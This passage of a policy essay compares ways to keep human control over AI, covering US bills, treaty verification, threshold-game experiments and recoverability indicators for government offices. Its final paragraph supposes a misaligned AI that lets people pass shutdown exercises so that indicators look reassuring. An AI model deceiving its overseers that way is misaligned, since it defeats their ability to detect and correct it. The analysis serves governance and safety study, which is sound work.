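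*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, goes much further in separating the two. It recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the two countries use the decade to solve alignment and spread power widely while keeping the whole process reversible. Yet by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

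Anyone who measured human control by employment would consider Plan A a disaster. Plan A presents its scenario as the least bad plan known, on the grounds that people could still change course. Whether they could depends partly on the argument, covered earlier, that governments look after citizens because they need their work. If that argument is correct, a country where 92% of people have no paid job may find it harder to reverse course than the scenario assumes. The employment figure wouldn't settle whether people could still change course, but it would be a good reason to check.

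### Writing rules that can be checked

A law against passing the point of no return would be useless, because proof that someone had broken it would come too late. Lawmakers need something inspectors can observe before that point.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Checks like this work because any trained expert can repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, since researchers can't yet inspect a model and produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

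A critical share is easier to check than a point of no return, because an auditor can count staff, seats and approvals. But an organisation can meet a quota without serving the quota's purpose. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month and the law says that people must decide at least 20% of them. The office could give its staff 2,000 changes of address and let the AI system decide the 500 disputed cases about disability. The office would comply with the law, but its staff would lose the skill of judging hard cases. A stricter law could require people to decide 20% of disputed cases, but that would give the office a reason to classify fewer cases as disputed.

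Several American proposals would regulate what AI systems can do rather than measure how much control humans have. One is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Roll Call reported in September in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

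This is a point-of-no-return proposal. It aims to stop anyone from building a system that could take control away from people, regardless of how much control they have left. Both of its definitions would be hard to apply. Some people think current systems already have general intelligence, and the phrase "a broad range" in the first definition leaves unclear whether those systems are covered. The second definition requires evidence about an ability that no responsible tester would let a system demonstrate in full.

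Representative Ro Khanna announced a narrower plan the same month. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist, and would add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. The ban targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate the research that produces better AI. It relies on the idea of a point of no return, since self-improving systems might advance too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

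A ban on recursive self-improvement also needs a way to tell when it is happening, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure it. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies. If a researcher chooses an experiment and an AI system writes the code, runs it and analyses the results, lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as recursive self-improvement. An outright ban on AI assistance would be easier to define but would stop much ordinary programming.

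The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, combines several kinds of limit. The outline they released on 19 November 2026 includes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Jacobs' office. The text followed on 2 December as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service.

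The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

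The limit on growth belongs with the point-of-no-return framing because its main effect is to buy time. If some measure of AI ability doubles every four months and a regulator slows it to one doubling a year, the measure would take three years instead of one to reach eight times its current level. The limit doesn't prevent AI from reaching that level, so the two extra years help only if people use them to prepare. The oversight clause is closer to the share framing, but someone still has to decide what level of oversight to specify. If that level is badly chosen, a company could meet it with people who approve everything, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they approved a dangerous command.

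Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Someone watching a share of jobs or offices might accept that delay, because such shares usually change slowly. Someone worried about a deadline would find it much harder to accept. Estimates cited by Peter Barnett suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of about 5 to 465 in 18 months.

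A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on capabilities, because an inspector could look at the dates in a company's computer logs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a company needs 60 days to use one model to build its successor, it could produce about six generations a year without a wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait. The company might still make up some of the time by training larger models or using the waiting period for other research.

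Counting has a clear advantage for writing rules, but the most useful things to count may be chips, days and trained staff, because a total share of human control would be much harder to audit.

### Getting rivals to cooperate

No country wants to give up an advantage in AI if its rivals will keep theirs. A known danger line might help, for a reason the economist Scott Barrett worked out for climate treaties.

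Cutting emissions is usually a prisoners' dilemma: all countries would be better off if they all cut, but each gains by leaving the cuts to others. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a catastrophic threshold can change this. If countries have agreed to cut just enough to stay below the threshold, any country that cuts less brings the catastrophe on itself as well as the others, so the treaty needs no other punishment. Cooperation becomes a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part if it expects enough others to do theirs.

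In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with groups of ten people who played for real money. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pot, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each player 5 cents. If the pot held too few chips at the end, every player lost a large sum. Before contributing, the players could propose a total and pledge an amount.

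In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips and that missing the target would cost each player €15. In another, the target was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the target could be any number from 100 to 200, and the players learned it only after they had contributed. In the fourth, both the target and the loss were uncertain.

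When players knew the target, they could nearly always be expected to cooperate and avoid the loss. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the target, but not knowing the size of the loss made little difference.

This follows from the payoffs. With a known target of 150 chips, each player can give 15, at a cost of €6. If the others keep their word, a player who gives one chip fewer saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. If the target is uncertain and the pot already holds more than 100 chips, one more €1 chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it. The 5-cent payment brings that to 20 cents, so the player keeps the euro, even though the chip would have been worth €2 to the group.

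Better science would help only if it narrowed the range enough. With a range of 50 chips instead of 100, an extra chip would be worth 35 cents to the person who gave it, still far less than it cost. With a range of 10, it would be worth €1.55. In this game, an extra chip breaks even at a range of about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that people cooperate below such a dividing line and fail to above it, and their results strongly supported it.

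In other threshold games, players cooperated least when they didn't know the odds, which is the usual situation with AI. Groups did better when members shared the burden fairly and showed early on that they were willing to contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which sums up these experiments, reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Talking about a possible threshold could therefore help even if nobody knows where it is, though perhaps not enough to keep people from crossing it.

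These games are only a rough guide to AI policy. The players risked tens of euros in a laboratory, while governments risk much more and answer to voters, armies and companies. The players also all knew that missing the target would hurt them equally, whereas some governments doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, and some may expect to gain from being first.

Contributions in the games also added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. That may not work for AI, because nine very careful countries can't make up for a tenth that builds a dangerous system. If ten countries promise not to build one and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, there is only a 60% chance that all ten will. The problem is easier at present because few countries can build the most advanced systems. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes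 that people are more likely to cooperate in coordination games if they can communicate and see what the others do.

The experiments don't favour either framing directly, because they tested a required contribution, not a date or a share of power. They suggest that what matters is how precisely rivals know where the line is, and nobody knows the point of no return or the critical share well. Announcing a number doesn't make the line's location more certain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note that climate negotiators first agreed on a limit of two degrees of warming in the Copenhagen Accord. Governments then had a common goal, but they still didn't know at what temperature the climate would tip, and countries have gone on emitting.

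The British prime minister's call in November 2026 for humans always to keep control of AI could have the same difficulty. It specifies neither a date nor a share of control. It is closest to the viability kernel, the set of situations from which people can avoid failure for ever, so it relies on the idea of a point of no return without identifying that point. Governments can easily agree with the principle, partly because it doesn't commit them to any particular action. Without specific obligations, nobody could say that a country had broken it.

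Rivals could instead create a line with known consequences. If two countries agreed to a stated limit on the computing power used to train a model, and each was sure to respond to a violation, perhaps by ending trade in chips, both would know exactly what would trigger a response. A more dangerous version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Either version works only if rivals can detect violations, and sabotage based on a mistake about what a rival is doing could start a war.

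Plan A relies on such an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power among the plan's methods. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win, so starting one wouldn't be worth it. Readers objected that a country could steer what the auditors see, and that China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America. Both objections seem reasonable, and the second shows that a low chance of winning may not be enough to deter cheating.

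Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to write Plan A, told Lawfare in August that he possibly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until America and China reach a deal. He now thinks serious American rules would make a deal more likely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from or steal. These arguments fit the laboratory finding that early contributions help groups cope with uncertainty, although countries that compete for power may respond less generously than people in experiments.

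### Using shares to protect recoverability

A combined approach would aim to protect recoverability and use share measures as indicators. Suppose a tax office needs 200 trained people to run without AI. A tenth of its trained staff leave each year, and new staff take two years to train. If the office waits until it has only 200 trained people before it recruits more, it will have about 162 by the time the recruits are ready. It should start recruiting when it still has about 250. If training took four years, it should start at about 305.

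The trigger is a headcount that an auditor can check. It is based on how long recovery would take, and it changes when the facts change. If a new AI system tripled the number of tax returns people had to process, even 305 might be far too low.

If the office fell below the trigger, it would stop handing over work, start training people and hold a shutdown exercise. Nobody would have to prove that control was nearly lost for good. The government could also discourage the office from sliding down to the limit by publishing how long each exercise took, so that a slow pass looked worse than a fast one.

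The same method could help a country choose which abilities to keep. The country would list the few that a rescue would depend on, such as collecting taxes, commanding the police and shutting down data centres. It would set an indicator for each and let the overall share of jobs or decisions held by humans vary more freely. It could then accept a fall in employment like Plan A's, provided those abilities survived.

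The strongest objection to this approach is that nobody can observe recoverability directly, so officials may protect the indicators instead. Their budgets and careers would depend on having 250 names on a list and passing an exercise each year. They could keep people on the list who had forgotten the work, and hold the exercise in the quietest week. Surprise exercises run by outsiders would make this harder, though they would cost more and ministries would resist them.

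Even outsiders would be little help against a misaligned AI like the one in *AI 2027*, because it would have good reason to let people pass such exercises. The indicators would then look most reassuring when a warning was most needed. The combined approach therefore works better against gradual loss than against a takeover. If a takeover is the larger danger, governments might do more good by preventing anyone from building such a system than by running even the best exercises afterwards.
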